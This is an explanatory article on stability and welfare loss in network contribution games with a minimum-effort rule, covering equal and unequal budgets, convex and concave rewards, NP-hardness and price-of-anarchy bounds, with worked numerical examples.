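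C would like to work with B, but B has no reason to agree. A full day with C would give B a reward of 8 instead of 10. Half a day with each colleague would give B 2.5 + 2 = 4.5, because half a day brings only a quarter of the full reward. Even with constant returns (10x and 8x), splitting the day would give B only 9.

The general proof measures effort in fractions of the common budget, so that hₑ(1) is what project e pays each partner when both work on it full time. It also assumes that a project with no effort pays nothing. With convex rewards, a fraction x of the budget then earns at most the same fraction of the full reward:

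hₑ(x) ≤ x · hₑ(1)

Now take any two players who share a project e′ but whom the recipe has not paired with each other. At least one of them has a partner, since the recipe does not stop while two free players share a project. Let u be the one who was paired first, in project e. Both players were free at that point, and the recipe chose e, so hₑ(1) is at least as large as hₑ′(1). If u now moves a fraction x of the budget to e′ and the other player matches it, u earns

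hₑ(1 − x) + hₑ′(x) ≤ (1 − x) · hₑ(1) + x · hₑ′(1) ≤ hₑ(1)

So u does not gain, and the two players have no joint move that benefits both. Moving alone does not help u either, because nobody else is offering u any effort.

The proof needs equal budgets because it uses a single number, hₑ(1), for what a project is worth to both partners. When budgets are equal, a project that takes up one partner's whole budget also takes up the other's. If u had two hours and the partner had one, the project could use only half of u's time. The partner would compare it with other ways of spending a whole budget, while u would also consider what the second hour could earn elsewhere. The two might then rank projects differently, leaving the recipe without a common ranking to follow.

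The outcome is also a strong equilibrium, which means that no group of any size can change its plans together in a way that benefits all its members. In any such group, the member whom the recipe paired first cannot gain from the change.

Anshelevich and Hoefer extend the recipe to projects with more than two members by picking the best-paying project whose members are all still free. The result is a setwise equilibrium. In the budget version of the laboratory game, seven units of effort earn each player $1.40 in the shared project and $0.70 in a private one, so the recipe assigns everyone to the shared project full time.

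If returns strictly increase, every pairwise equilibrium is all-or-nothing, whether or not it comes from the recipe. To see why, suppose some projects receive only part of their members' budgets, and pick the one with the highest full-time reward. Both partners split their effort among part-time projects, each of which earns less than a proportional share of its full-time reward. Each partner's total is therefore less than the chosen project's full-time reward, so both would gain by committing to it fully. For instance, if A, B and C each split the day evenly, A earns 4 and B earns 4.5, but A and B could earn 10 each by working together full time.

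Part-time arrangements can be stable when returns are constant. If all three projects returned 10x, everyone could split the day evenly and earn 10, and no pair could do better.

### One player with less time

An example by Anshelevich and Hoefer shows how one smaller budget can rule out a stable outcome. Four players, U, V, W and Z, stand in a line, and each shares a project with the next. U, V and W have two hours each, but Z has only one. For x hours of matched effort, each partner receives

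- 2x² in the project between U and V,
- 5x in the project between V and W,
- 6x in the project between W and Z.

None of these projects has diminishing returns. Suppose that V and W begin by spending all their time together.

| Arrangement | U | V | W | Z | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V and W spend two hours together | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | W moves one hour to the project with Z |
| W spends one hour with V and one with Z | 0 | 5 | 11 | 6 | V and U spend two hours together |
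| U and V spend two hours together, W and Z one | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 | V and W spend two hours together |

Both partners gain from each change, and the third change brings everyone back to the start.

No division of the players' time is stable, so they cannot escape the cycle by dividing it differently. Let x be the number of hours that V and W match.

- If x is more than 1, W has less than an hour left for Z. W and Z both gain by moving some of W's time to their project, which pays W 6 an hour instead of 5.
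- If x is above 0 but no more than 1, V earns at most 5x + 2(2 − x)², which equals 8 − 3x + 2x² and is less than 8. V and U would both gain by spending two hours together, which pays 8 each.
- If x is 0, V earns at most 8 and W at most 6. They would earn 10 each by spending two hours together.

W wants to work with V part time, but V wants W full time or not at all. W's best project is the one with Z, but Z can spend only an hour on it, so W wants to spend the other hour with V. An hour with W gives V a reward of 5 but reduces V's reward from working with U from 8 to 2.

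The instability is fairly mild, because V's reward rises only from 8 to 10 when V leaves U for W. If V had to give up more than 2 points to change plans, the arrangement in the last row of the table would be stable.

### Three ways to restore stability

If Z's budget rises to two hours, everyone has the same budget and the recipe applies. A full-time project now gives 12 each to W and Z, 10 each to V and W, or 8 each to U and V. The recipe pairs W with Z first and then U with V.

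V would still prefer W to U, since 10 is more than 8. But W would lose a point for every hour it moved from Z to V. W and Z already earn the most they can in any arrangement, so neither will agree to a change, and U has nobody else to work with. This is also the only pairwise equilibrium. In any other arrangement, either W and Z would both gain by working together full time, or U and V would.

The outcome is also stable if U, V and W have only one hour each, like Z. The same two pairs form, with W and Z earning 6 each and U and V earning 2 each. The four players then earn 16 in total, whereas their total never falls below 20 during the cycle. Cutting the larger budgets to one hour would thus make the outcome stable but leave the group worse off.

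But budgets do not have to be exactly equal. With the same rewards, the two pairs are already stable when Z has at least 1.75 hours. V gains by joining W only if they spend more than 1.5 hours together. W would then have less than half an hour for Z and earn less than 10.5 in total, which is no improvement because W already earns 10.5 from 1.75 hours with Z.

A stable outcome also exists if Z has 0.5 hours or less. W can then offer V at least 1.5 hours, which is enough to keep V from returning to U full time. The game lacks a pairwise equilibrium only when Z's budget is between 0.5 and 1.75 hours. Equal budgets are therefore sufficient but not necessary for stability, and a moderate inequality can prevent a stable outcome when a much larger one would not.

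Changing the project between U and V so that it yields 4x instead of 2x² also restores stability, without any change to the budgets. Two hours there still yield 8, but one hour now yields 4 instead of 2. V can then get 9 by spending one hour with U and one with W, which is better than spending two hours with U. W spends one hour with V and one with Z, gets 11 and has no better option. The instability therefore required both unequal budgets and increasing returns, although one project with increasing returns was enough.

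### Why it can be hard to tell

For four players in a line, one can check every case by hand. For large networks with convex rewards and unequal budgets, Anshelevich and Hoefer prove that deciding whether a pairwise equilibrium exists is NP-hard. A fast method that worked for every such network would also give fast methods for many other problems, including scheduling and logic problems for which researchers have found none in decades of work. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

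The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a network. The puzzle has variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions. Each condition has three options, such as "P is true, or Q is false, or R is true", and at least one of them must hold. The task is to find out whether some choice of values meets every condition.

For each variable, the network has a decision player linked to a "true" player and a "false" player. Each link is a project with steeply increasing returns and large rewards, so the decision player works full time with one of the two players and leaves the other free. The variable counts as true if the "true" player is free and false otherwise.

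For each condition, the network has a copy of the unstable line U, V, W, Z. In each copy, Z is also linked to the three players who represent the condition's options, and these projects pay 7 an hour. If at least one of those players is free, Z works with that player instead of with W, because the project with W pays only 6. V and W then spend two hours together, and the line is stable. If all three players are busy, Z can work only with W, and the line has no stable arrangement.

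The whole network therefore has a pairwise equilibrium exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for checking whether any network has such an equilibrium could also be used to solve every puzzle quickly.

The proof makes it very unlikely that anyone will find a quick general test for unequal budgets. It doesn't show that unstable networks are common. The networks it uses are artificial, and many real networks with unequal budgets may be easy to analyze. With equal budgets and convex rewards, no test is necessary, and a computer can run the recipe in little more time than it takes to sort the projects by their full-time rewards.

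### Equal budgets with unequal time left over

Equal budgets no longer guarantee stability if some projects have increasing returns and others have diminishing returns, because projects with diminishing returns can take more time from some people than from others.

A simplified version of Anshelevich and Hoefer's construction shows how. Suppose U, V, W and Z now have ten hours each, and each also has a side project with a separate partner who has ten hours and no other projects. Each side project pays 100 per matched hour up to a limit, and nothing for further time. The limit is eight hours for U, V and W, and nine hours for Z.

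An extra hour in the original line never adds as much as 40 points, even if U and V put all ten hours into their project. All four players therefore fill their side projects first, which leaves U, V and W with two hours each and Z with one. These are the budgets that caused the cycle, so the network has no pairwise equilibrium even though all eight people have equal budgets.

Anshelevich and Hoefer show that deciding whether a pairwise equilibrium exists is NP-hard even when all budgets are equal. To prove this, they add side projects to the network from the logic puzzle. The rewards of these projects grow with the square root of effort up to a limit.

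Two colleagues with forty-hour weeks may thus have unequal budgets for joint research. If one teaches for thirty hours a week and the other for ten, they have ten and thirty hours left for research. An employer who wanted to use equal budgets to stabilize research partnerships would have to compare the time people have left after their other commitments, not their contracted hours.

Limits on individual projects can cause the same problem. In the eight-person network, returns do not diminish until a side project reaches its limit, yet no stable outcome exists. Anshelevich and Hoefer suggested such limits for further study. *Stability and Perfection in Constrained Weighted Network Games* (2026) includes them in a model of research collaboration, where each researcher has a limited capacity and each paper has its own limit and can have any number of authors. If the limits on papers differ,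 equal research capacities alone may not make collaboration stable.

### Why diminishing returns work with any budgets

When returns diminish or stay constant in every project, a pairwise equilibrium exists however unequal the budgets are. Constructing it requires a different method in this case because players usually want to divide their time among projects.

1. Each free player works out the best way to divide his or her remaining time, assuming that free partners will match any amount.
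2. Each of them also works out how much a little more time would be worth under that plan, per hour.
3. The player with the highest figure carries out the plan, and the partners match it.
4. The remaining players repeat the process with the time they have left.

For example, suppose U, V and W have five hours each and Z has one. Each partner receives 2√x from the U–V and W–Z projects, and √x from the V–W project.

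| Player | Hours | Ideal division | Value of extra time, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 5 | 5 with V | 0.45 |
| V | 5 | 4 with U, 1 with W | 0.50 |
| W | 5 | 1 with V, 4 with Z | 0.50 |
| Z | 1 | 1 with W | 1.00 |

Z has the highest figure, so the recipe first fixes one hour for W and Z. W had hoped for four hours with Z and now wants to spend its other four hours with V. Extra time is now worth less to W, at 0.25 per hour, so V comes next. V spends four hours with U and one with W, as planned, and both have enough time to match this. U earns 4 in total, V earns 5, W earns 3 and Z earns 2.

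The recipe never requires partners to give more than they want to. With diminishing returns, extra time is worth most to a player who has been able to put only a little into each project. So when two free players share a project, the one with the higher figure wants to spend no more time on it than the other does. If their figures are equal, the recipe starts with a player who asks for no more than the partners want to give.

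This is also why the result is stable. Z earns as much as if Z could dictate W's contribution, so Z has no reason to join any change. V then earns as much as if V could dictate what both partners do, so V has none either. U and W would like more time from their partners but cannot get it. As with convex rewards, the argument covers groups of any size, because in any group the member whose plan the recipe fixed first cannot gain.

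If returns strictly diminish in every project, this is the only pairwise equilibrium. In any other arrangement, the first player in the recipe could do better, either alone or with a partner who would also gain. Pairwise equilibrium therefore narrows down the possible outcomes much more than Nash equilibrium does.

A stable outcome can still leave a lot of effort unused. In the example, W has three hours that neither V nor Z will match, and U has one unmatched hour. Z has no more time, and V has better uses for its time. Neither is holding back out of doubt about what W will do, as players in the laboratory game might.

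Diminishing returns prevent the deadlock in the earlier line by making part-time arrangements attractive. The first hour with each partner is the most valuable, so V is willing to give W one hour and spend the rest with U. Anshelevich and Hoefer leave open what diminishing returns imply for projects with three or more members.

### How much depends on the minimum rule

Equal budgets do not have the same effect under other rules for combining effort. Anshelevich and Hoefer give an example with three players, A, B and C, who have one hour each. Each pair shares a project that rewards both partners for the sum of their efforts. The A-B and B-C projects give each partner a reward of 3 for every hour either contributes, and the A-C project gives 2.

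Acting alone, A and C each put their hour into the project with B, where it earns them 3 instead of the 2 it would earn in the project A and C share. But if both move their hour to the shared project, each gives up 3 and receives 4. That is not stable either, because each can then gain by going back to B while still benefiting from the other's hour. The game therefore has no pairwise equilibrium, even though budgets are equal and returns are constant. Under the minimum rule, this conflict doesn't arise because nobody can benefit from a partner's hour without matching it.

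If the reward is proportional to the product of the two contributions, a pairwise equilibrium exists whatever the budgets are. When one partner has two hours and the other has one, the first partner's second hour doubles the reward. Both can spend their whole budgets without wasting any time, so pairing off the best projects works even when budgets differ. Unequal budgets are a problem under the minimum rule because the player with more time has hours that the partner cannot match.

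With diminishing returns, the minimum rule helps keep the outcome stable. Suppose each of three players has one hour, and each pair shares a project that gives both partners a reward of √(xy), where x and y are their contributions. The only possible stable outcome is an equal split, which gives each player a total reward of 1. But if A and B each move a quarter of an hour from their projects with C to their joint project, both earn about 1.10, because C's unmatched time still adds to the rewards from the other two projects. If the reward were instead the square root of the lower contribution, the same move would reduce A's and B's total rewards from about 1.41 to 1.37.

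The results also assume that both partners receive the same reward. *Friendship, Altruism, and Reward Sharing in Stable Matching and Contribution Games* (Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Hoefer, 2012) points out that a stable matching may not exist when partners receive different rewards. The same can happen in a minimum-effort game with equal budgets. Suppose A, B and C have one hour each, and rewards grow with the square of matched effort. For a full hour together, A gets 2 with B and 1 with C, B gets 2 with C and 1 with A, and C gets 2 with A and 1 with B.

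If A and B work together, B can do better with C, who is alone and will agree. C can then do better by leaving B for A, and A can then do better by leaving C for B. Dividing time between partners does not help, because returns are increasing and at least one pair would always gain by working together full time. The three players have no common ranking of projects, since each project is one partner's first choice and the other's second.

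A stable matching can exist even when partners receive unequal rewards. Anshelevich and colleagues prove that one exists under several natural rules for dividing the reward, including some where the shares depend on fixed characteristics of the two partners. They also study players who care about others' rewards as well as their own. If partners share equally and players care at least as much about those close to them in the network as about those further away, every matching that is stable among selfish players remains stable.

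### Do players reach the stable outcome?

The recipes prove that a stable outcome exists, but following them requires someone to compare all the players and choose who goes first. In a real network, people would more likely start from their current arrangement and make improvements alone or in pairs. With convex rewards and equal budgets, such improvements need not lead to a stable outcome.

Anshelevich and Hoefer found an endless cycle in a nine-player network that joins two copies of the unstable line through a central player. Projects with the central player yield 1,000 per matched hour. Each Z spends one of its two hours there, leaving one for its line, so both lines go through the same cycle as before.

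Each Z would gain by getting the central player's full attention, and the arrangement would then be close to a stable one. But the central player earns 2,000 either way, so it has no reason to agree. Under the recipe, the central player would work with one Z full time. The other Z would work with the W in its line for a reward of 12, compared with at least 1,000 in the arrangement that never settles.

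This example depends on constant returns, which leave the central player indifferent. If returns strictly increased, the central player and one Z would both gain by working together full time. More generally, the two players with the best full-time project would then earn more from it than from any other use of their time. Once they had a chance to move together and made the change that was best for both, they would never leave that project. The same would be true of the best project among the remaining players, and so on until everyone had settled. Anshelevich and Hoefer use this argument to prove fast convergence for another class of rewards, and it also works for the minimum rule when budgets are equal.

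With strictly and smoothly diminishing returns, players do approach the stable outcome, even if their budgets differ. Suppose an extra matched hour would add the most value in one project, but both partners are spending time on something less valuable. They will move some of that time to this project when they get the chance. That lowers the value of a further hour there, and no best response can raise the value of an extra hour in another project above the old maximum. The highest value among the unsettled projects can therefore never rise, and eventually at least one partner in each project has no better use for his or her time.

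Players still approach the equilibrium when Anshelevich and Hoefer let them all decide at the same time instead of taking turns. Each player chooses whether to change plans alone or propose a joint change to one partner, and two players change plans together only if they propose to each other.

A network that never settles may still work reasonably well. *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (Bachrach, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2013) studies groups that keep forming at random and choosing whatever maximizes their members' combined reward. It proves a lower limit on long-run average welfare, even for games without a stable outcome. In the four-player line, the arrangements in the cycle give total rewards of 20, 22 and 28, and 28 is the highest total possible. If the players spent equal time in each arrangement, they would earn about 83 percent of the maximum on average.

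## How much welfare can a stable outcome lose?

When B and C abandon A and D to work together, the outcome is stable but total welfare can fall. For two-person projects under the minimum rule, Anshelevich and Hoefer prove that such losses often have a limit. The table shows the highest possible price of anarchy for pairwise equilibria. A value of 2 means that the best possible welfare is at most twice that of any stable outcome.

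| Returns to joint effort | Equal budgets | Unequal budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing or constant in every project (convex) | 2 | No limit |
| Diminishing or constant in every project (concave) | 2 | 2 |
| Increasing in some projects, diminishing in others | No limit | No limit |

The figures apply only to networks that have a pairwise equilibrium. For Nash equilibria, the loss has no limit in any row.

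### A line of four that loses almost half

Suppose each player in the line of A, B, C and D has one hour. The outer projects give each partner 1 per matched hour, as before, and the middle project gives 1.10. Total welfare is 4 if everyone works in the outer projects, and 2.20 if B and C work together.

The second outcome is the only pairwise equilibrium. In any other outcome, B and C each earn less than 1.10, because time outside the middle project earns them at most 1 per hour. Both would therefore gain by working together full time. Because there is only one equilibrium, the price of stability and the price of anarchy are both 4/2.20, or about 1.82. If the middle project pays 1 + ε instead, the stable total is 2 + 2ε, and both ratios approach 2 as ε goes to zero.

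At ε = 0, the outer projects become stable too, because B and C no longer gain by leaving them. The price of stability drops to 1, while the price of anarchy is exactly 2. So even a tiny advantage for the middle project makes the better outcome unstable.

B and C coordinate here, but A and D lose everything they had, so a limit on total welfare loss does not protect any particular player.

### Why constant returns cannot lose more

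With constant returns, the proof assigns a value to each player's time. Let cₑ be each partner's reward per matched hour on project e, and let xₑ be the number of matched hours. Total welfare is the sum of 2cₑxₑ over all projects, and the best outcome maximizes this sum without exceeding anyone's budget. This is a linear program, so it has a companion problem, called its dual, that gives an upper limit on the maximum.

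The dual here assigns each player u a price yᵤ per hour. For every project, the prices of the two partners' time must together cover the rewards that an hour of joint work produces:

yᵤ + yᵥ ≥ 2cₑ

However the players divide their time, total welfare is then at most the sum of (yᵤ + yᵥ)·xₑ over all projects. That sum is at most the total price of everyone's budget, because no player can spend more hours than they have. Any set of prices that satisfies the condition therefore gives an upper bound on welfare.

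A pairwise equilibrium suggests suitable prices. Let aᵤ be player u's average payoff per available hour, calculated as u's equilibrium payoff divided by u's budget. In every project e, at least one partner has an average of cₑ or more. If both averages were lower, each partner would have some time that was idle or earning less than cₑ, and both would gain by moving a little of it to project e.

Doubling each player's average therefore gives prices that satisfy the condition. At these prices, the total value of everyone's time is exactly twice the equilibrium's total welfare, so the best possible welfare is at most twice the equilibrium's.

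In the line of four, B and C average 1.10 per hour, so their prices are 2.20 each. A and D earn nothing and have prices of zero. The ceiling is 4.40, slightly above the true maximum of 4.

This proof does not require equal budgets because it compares earnings per hour. With constant returns, if two partners can gain from moving an hour of their time, they can also gain from moving a few minutes.

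### Increasing returns and equal budgets

With increasing returns, two partners may gain nothing by moving a small part of their budgets, even if moving a large part would gain them a lot. Anshelevich and Hoefer therefore consider what happens when both partners move their whole budgets.

As before, each budget is 1 and hₑ(1) is the full-time reward from project e. Let wᵤ be player u's total payoff in a pairwise equilibrium. If u and v are the partners in project e, at least one of wᵤ and wᵥ must be hₑ(1) or more, since otherwise both players would gain by switching to e full time. Therefore, wᵤ + wᵥ ≥ hₑ(1).

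Now suppose that the best outcome puts a fraction xₑ of each partner's budget into project e. Because rewards are convex,

hₑ(xₑ) ≤ xₑ · hₑ(1) ≤ xₑ · (wᵤ + wᵥ)

Adding up this inequality over all projects gives half of the best possible welfare on the left, because each project pays two people. The right side becomes the sum of the players' equilibrium payoffs, each multiplied by the fraction of that player's budget that the best outcome uses. That fraction is at most 1, so the right side is at most the total welfare of the equilibrium. The best possible welfare is therefore at most twice the equilibrium welfare.

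This proof uses equal budgets twice, to allow both partners to work full time on the same project and to ensure that each player's fractions add up to no more than 1. If one player has ten hours and each of ten partners has one hour, a project that takes a partner's whole budget uses only a tenth of the first player's time. The first player can therefore take part in all ten projects, and the fractions add up to 10.

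The same steps give a limit when budgets are only roughly equal. If no player has more than R times the budget of any partner, the fractions for each player add up to at most R, and the price of anarchy is at most 2R. For example, if the larger budget in each pair is at most 10 percent above the smaller one, the limit is 2.2.

### One person with many small partners

The loss can be much larger when budgets are very unequal. Suppose W and P have ten hours each. Their joint project gives each of them max(0, x − 9) for x matched hours, so the first nine hours yield nothing. Ten other people have one hour each, and each shares a project with W that gives both partners 0.9 per matched hour. No project in this network has diminishing returns.

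| How W spends ten hours | W earns | P earns | The ten earn in total | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten with P | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Nine with P, one with one of the ten | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Eight with P, one with each of two of the ten | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| One with each of the ten | 9 | 0 | 9 | 18 |

It is a pairwise equilibrium for W to spend all ten hours with P. Nobody can gain by moving alone, because no other project has unmatched effort. If W moves y hours (at most 1) to a project with one of the ten other players, who matches them, W gains 0.9y there but loses y with P. P has no other project, and the ten have no projects with one another. The stable total is 2 and the best possible total is 18, so the price of anarchy is 9.

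The example also works with K small partners instead of ten. W and P then have K hours each, and their project yields a return only for the last hour. The stable total is still 2, but serving all K partners yields 1.8K, so the ratio is 0.9K and grows without limit.

Unlike the line of four, this network has an efficient equilibrium. When W spends an hour with each of the ten, they all earn as much as they can and have no reason to leave. The price of stability is therefore 1, and the bad equilibrium is a coordination failure, which W could end by approaching two of the ten at once.

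Giving everyone ten hours would also end it, because W and any one of the ten could then work together full time and earn 9 each. But equal budgets do not help if each of those ten projects can use only one hour, because the numbers in the table then stay the same. Those ten projects have diminishing returns, since they pay nothing after the first hour, while the project with P has increasing returns. This version therefore shows why the last row of the first table has no limit.

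If a project's reward is proportional to the product of the two contributions instead of their minimum, the limit of 2 holds whatever the budgets are. W could then put all ten hours into a project with one small partner and produce as much total welfare as by spreading them over ten. Under the minimum rule, W's time is valuable only if W divides it among many partners, which a single pair cannot arrange.

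### Why budgets do not matter with diminishing returns

For concave rewards, Anshelevich and Hoefer compare a pairwise equilibrium with the best outcome, project by project. A project is neglected here if it receives less time in the equilibrium than in the best outcome, and favored if it receives more. In the line of four, the outer projects are neglected and the middle one is favored.

Suppose the two partners in a neglected project raised their time on it to the best level, using idle hours or hours from favored projects. Because the equilibrium is stable, at least one of them would not gain. That partner would lose at least as much reward from other projects as the extra hours would add to the reward from the neglected one.

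One player may block several neglected projects in this way, each needing some of that player's hours. With diminishing returns, each further hour withdrawn from a favored project loses more value than the one before. Withdrawing the hours for all the neglected projects at once therefore loses at least as much as the sum of the losses from doing so for each project separately. This total loss is at most the difference between what the player's favored projects yield in the equilibrium and what they would yield in the best outcome.

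Adding this up over all players shows that, relative to the best outcome, the neglected projects lose at most twice what the favored projects gain. The factor is two because both partners in a favored project may be blocking changes elsewhere. Total welfare in the best outcome is therefore at most twice that in the equilibrium. In the line of four, the middle project's reward of 1.10 counts once for B and once for C, which covers the reward of 1 that each outer project loses.

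W's situation shows how the argument fails with increasing returns. W loses 1 by moving one hour away from P, which is more than the 0.9 any one of the ten can offer. But W would also lose only 1 by moving all ten hours. Considering the ten refusals separately counts that loss ten times, so serving everyone appears to lose W 10.

The limit of 2 also holds under other rules for combining effort, as long as extra effort by either partner has diminishing returns. However, some of these games, such as the one with three players and rewards of √(xy), have no pairwise equilibrium.

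### Larger groups and larger projects

W's bad equilibrium is stable only because no more than two people can change their plans together. It is not a strong equilibrium, which must also withstand joint changes by larger groups. Bachrach and colleagues prove that every strong equilibrium in these networks achieves at least half of the best possible welfare, whatever the budgets and the shape of the returns, provided that extra effort never lowers a reward.

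To see why, suppose everyone considers switching to the best outcome together. At least one person would not gain, because otherwise the group would switch. That person goes first on a list, and the others consider switching without them. Again, at least one would not gain, and that person goes second. This continues until everyone is on the list.

In the equilibrium, each person earns at least as much as they would by switching together with everyone further down the list. After that switch, the person would earn the best-outcome reward from every project shared with someone further down. Adding up these rewards across all people counts each project once, because one partner always comes before the other. The sum is half of the best possible welfare, because each project rewards two people.

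This result weakens the case that unequal budgets cause W's problem. With equal budgets and increasing returns, the welfare loss is limited even if only pairs can agree on a joint move. It is also limited when budgets differ, provided larger groups can agree. But a strong equilibrium may not exist with unequal budgets, and large groups may be unable to agree.

For projects with more than two members, the corresponding test is setwise equilibrium. With equal budgets and convex rewards, Anshelevich and Hoefer prove that its price of anarchy is at most k, where k is the number of members in the largest project. As before, at least one member of every project must earn that project's full-time reward. The limit rises from 2 to k because each project in the best outcome may now reward as many as k people.

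A larger version of the line shows that the loss can come close to this limit. Suppose three people share a central project that gives each of them 1.10 for working full time. Each also belongs to a separate outer project with two people who have no other options, and full-time work there gives each of its three members 1. Returns are constant and all nine people have equal budgets. The three in the middle choose the central project, so the total payoff is 3.30, while the outer projects would have produced 9. With k members in every project, the totals are 1.10k and k².

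This loss comes from competition between projects. If a game has only one project, a setwise equilibrium loses no welfare, because all the members can move together to the effort that brings the highest reward. The limit of k therefore doesn't estimate how badly a group of k people will coordinate.

### How tempting is it to leave the best outcome?

The best outcome may be unstable, but Anshelevich and Hoefer prove that it is always a 2-approximate equilibrium, which means that no player can more than double their payoff by moving alone and no two partners can both do so by moving together. A player moving alone cannot gain at all, because half of total welfare is a potential function. These results hold for two-person projects with any budgets and returns.

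When two partners move together, their combined payoff is at least T and at most 2T, where T is the total reward of all projects that involve either of them, counting each project once. This is because both partners receive the reward from their joint project, while only one of them receives the reward from any other project.

A joint move changes only these projects, so it changes total welfare by twice the change in T. Since welfare is already at its maximum, no joint move can increase T. The partners' combined payoff was at least T before the move and is at most 2T after it, so it can at most double. The partners therefore cannot both more than double their individual payoffs.

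If the middle project in the line of four pays 1.99 per hour, the outer projects still give the highest total payoff, at 4 compared with 3.98. But B and C could each increase their payoff by 99 percent by leaving the outer projects for the middle one.

The best outcome can therefore last if people change partners only for a large enough gain. *Anarchy, Stability, and Utopia* (Anshelevich, Das and Naamad, 2011) studies this for matchings, where each person works full time with at most one partner. In its model, two people form a new pair only if each would get more than α times their current payoff. If partners receive equal rewards and α is between 1 and 2, at least one stable matching achieves at least α/2 of the best possible welfare. For example, if people change partners only for a gain of more than 50 percent, at least one stable matching achieves at least three quarters of the maximum.

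The procedure for finding such a matching starts with the best one and considers every possible pair, beginning with the most valuable. It lets two people leave their current partners only if both would gain by more than the required factor. In simulations, requiring a gain of more than 10 percent was enough to make the result nearly as good as the best matching.

But switching costs also keep bad matchings stable. At α = 2, a stable matching may achieve only a quarter of the best welfare. Suppose the outer projects in the line of four give each partner 2 and the middle one gives each partner 1. If B and C are already together, they stay, because leaving could only double their payoffs and they would need more than that to switch. Total welfare is then 2 instead of 8. Switching costs are therefore useful mainly when someone can arrange a good matching first.

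These figures depend on partners receiving the same reward. *Beyond Stability* (Fernandez Abad, Klumper and Schäfer, 2026) studies two-sided matching, as between workers and employers, when partners' rewards can differ. If neither partner in any match gets more than twice as much as the other, a stable matching may achieve only a third of the best possible welfare. The best matching is then sure to last only if people won't switch partners for less than triple their current payoff. As the permitted inequality grows, the share of the best welfare that a stable matching guarantees falls toward zero.

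It can also be hard to find the best matching that small switching costs would keep stable. Fernandez Abad and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard when the gain required to switch is close to zero, although their method quickly finds a matching that meets the best general guarantee.

### How large are typical losses?

The limit of 2 is a worst case for the networks it covers, so the loss in any one of them may be smaller. *Stable Matching as Transport* (2024) proves the guarantee of one half for a broader class of matching markets and calls its bounds conservative because they cover the stable matchings with the lowest welfare.

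Anshelevich and colleagues also simulated matchings with random rewards. Their markets had 100 people on each side, and each person had from two to about ten possible partners. When both partners received the same reward, stable matchings achieved more than 90 percent of the best possible welfare on average, and almost never less than 85 percent in any single run. In one-sided networks, including ones where a few people had very many links, the average was above 95 percent.

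A likely reason is that the worst case requires an unlucky combination of rewards. In the line of four, the middle project is barely better than either outer project, and A and D have nobody else to work with. With random rewards and several possible partners, people who lose a partner can often find another, and a pair that breaks up two other pairs may gain much more than 10 percent.

The simulations are most informative about two-sided networks with equal budgets and strictly increasing returns, where every pairwise equilibrium is a matching and so is the best outcome. They do not cover people who split their time or have unequal budgets, and W's bad equilibrium depends on both. Real networks may also have less favorable patterns of rewards than random ones. In another simulation, one side's payoffs were 10,000 times as high as the other's, but the side with the low payoffs got its preferred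 stable matching. The share of welfare achieved was considerably lower, though still well above one half.

Even an accurate ratio can be a poor guide to how well people are doing. In another simulation, Anshelevich and colleagues made people agree more closely about who was a valuable partner. Stable matchings then came closer to the best possible total, but the average person earned less. When tastes differ, two people can be worth more to each other than to anyone else, and stable matchings capture some of that extra value even if they fall further short of the best possible total.
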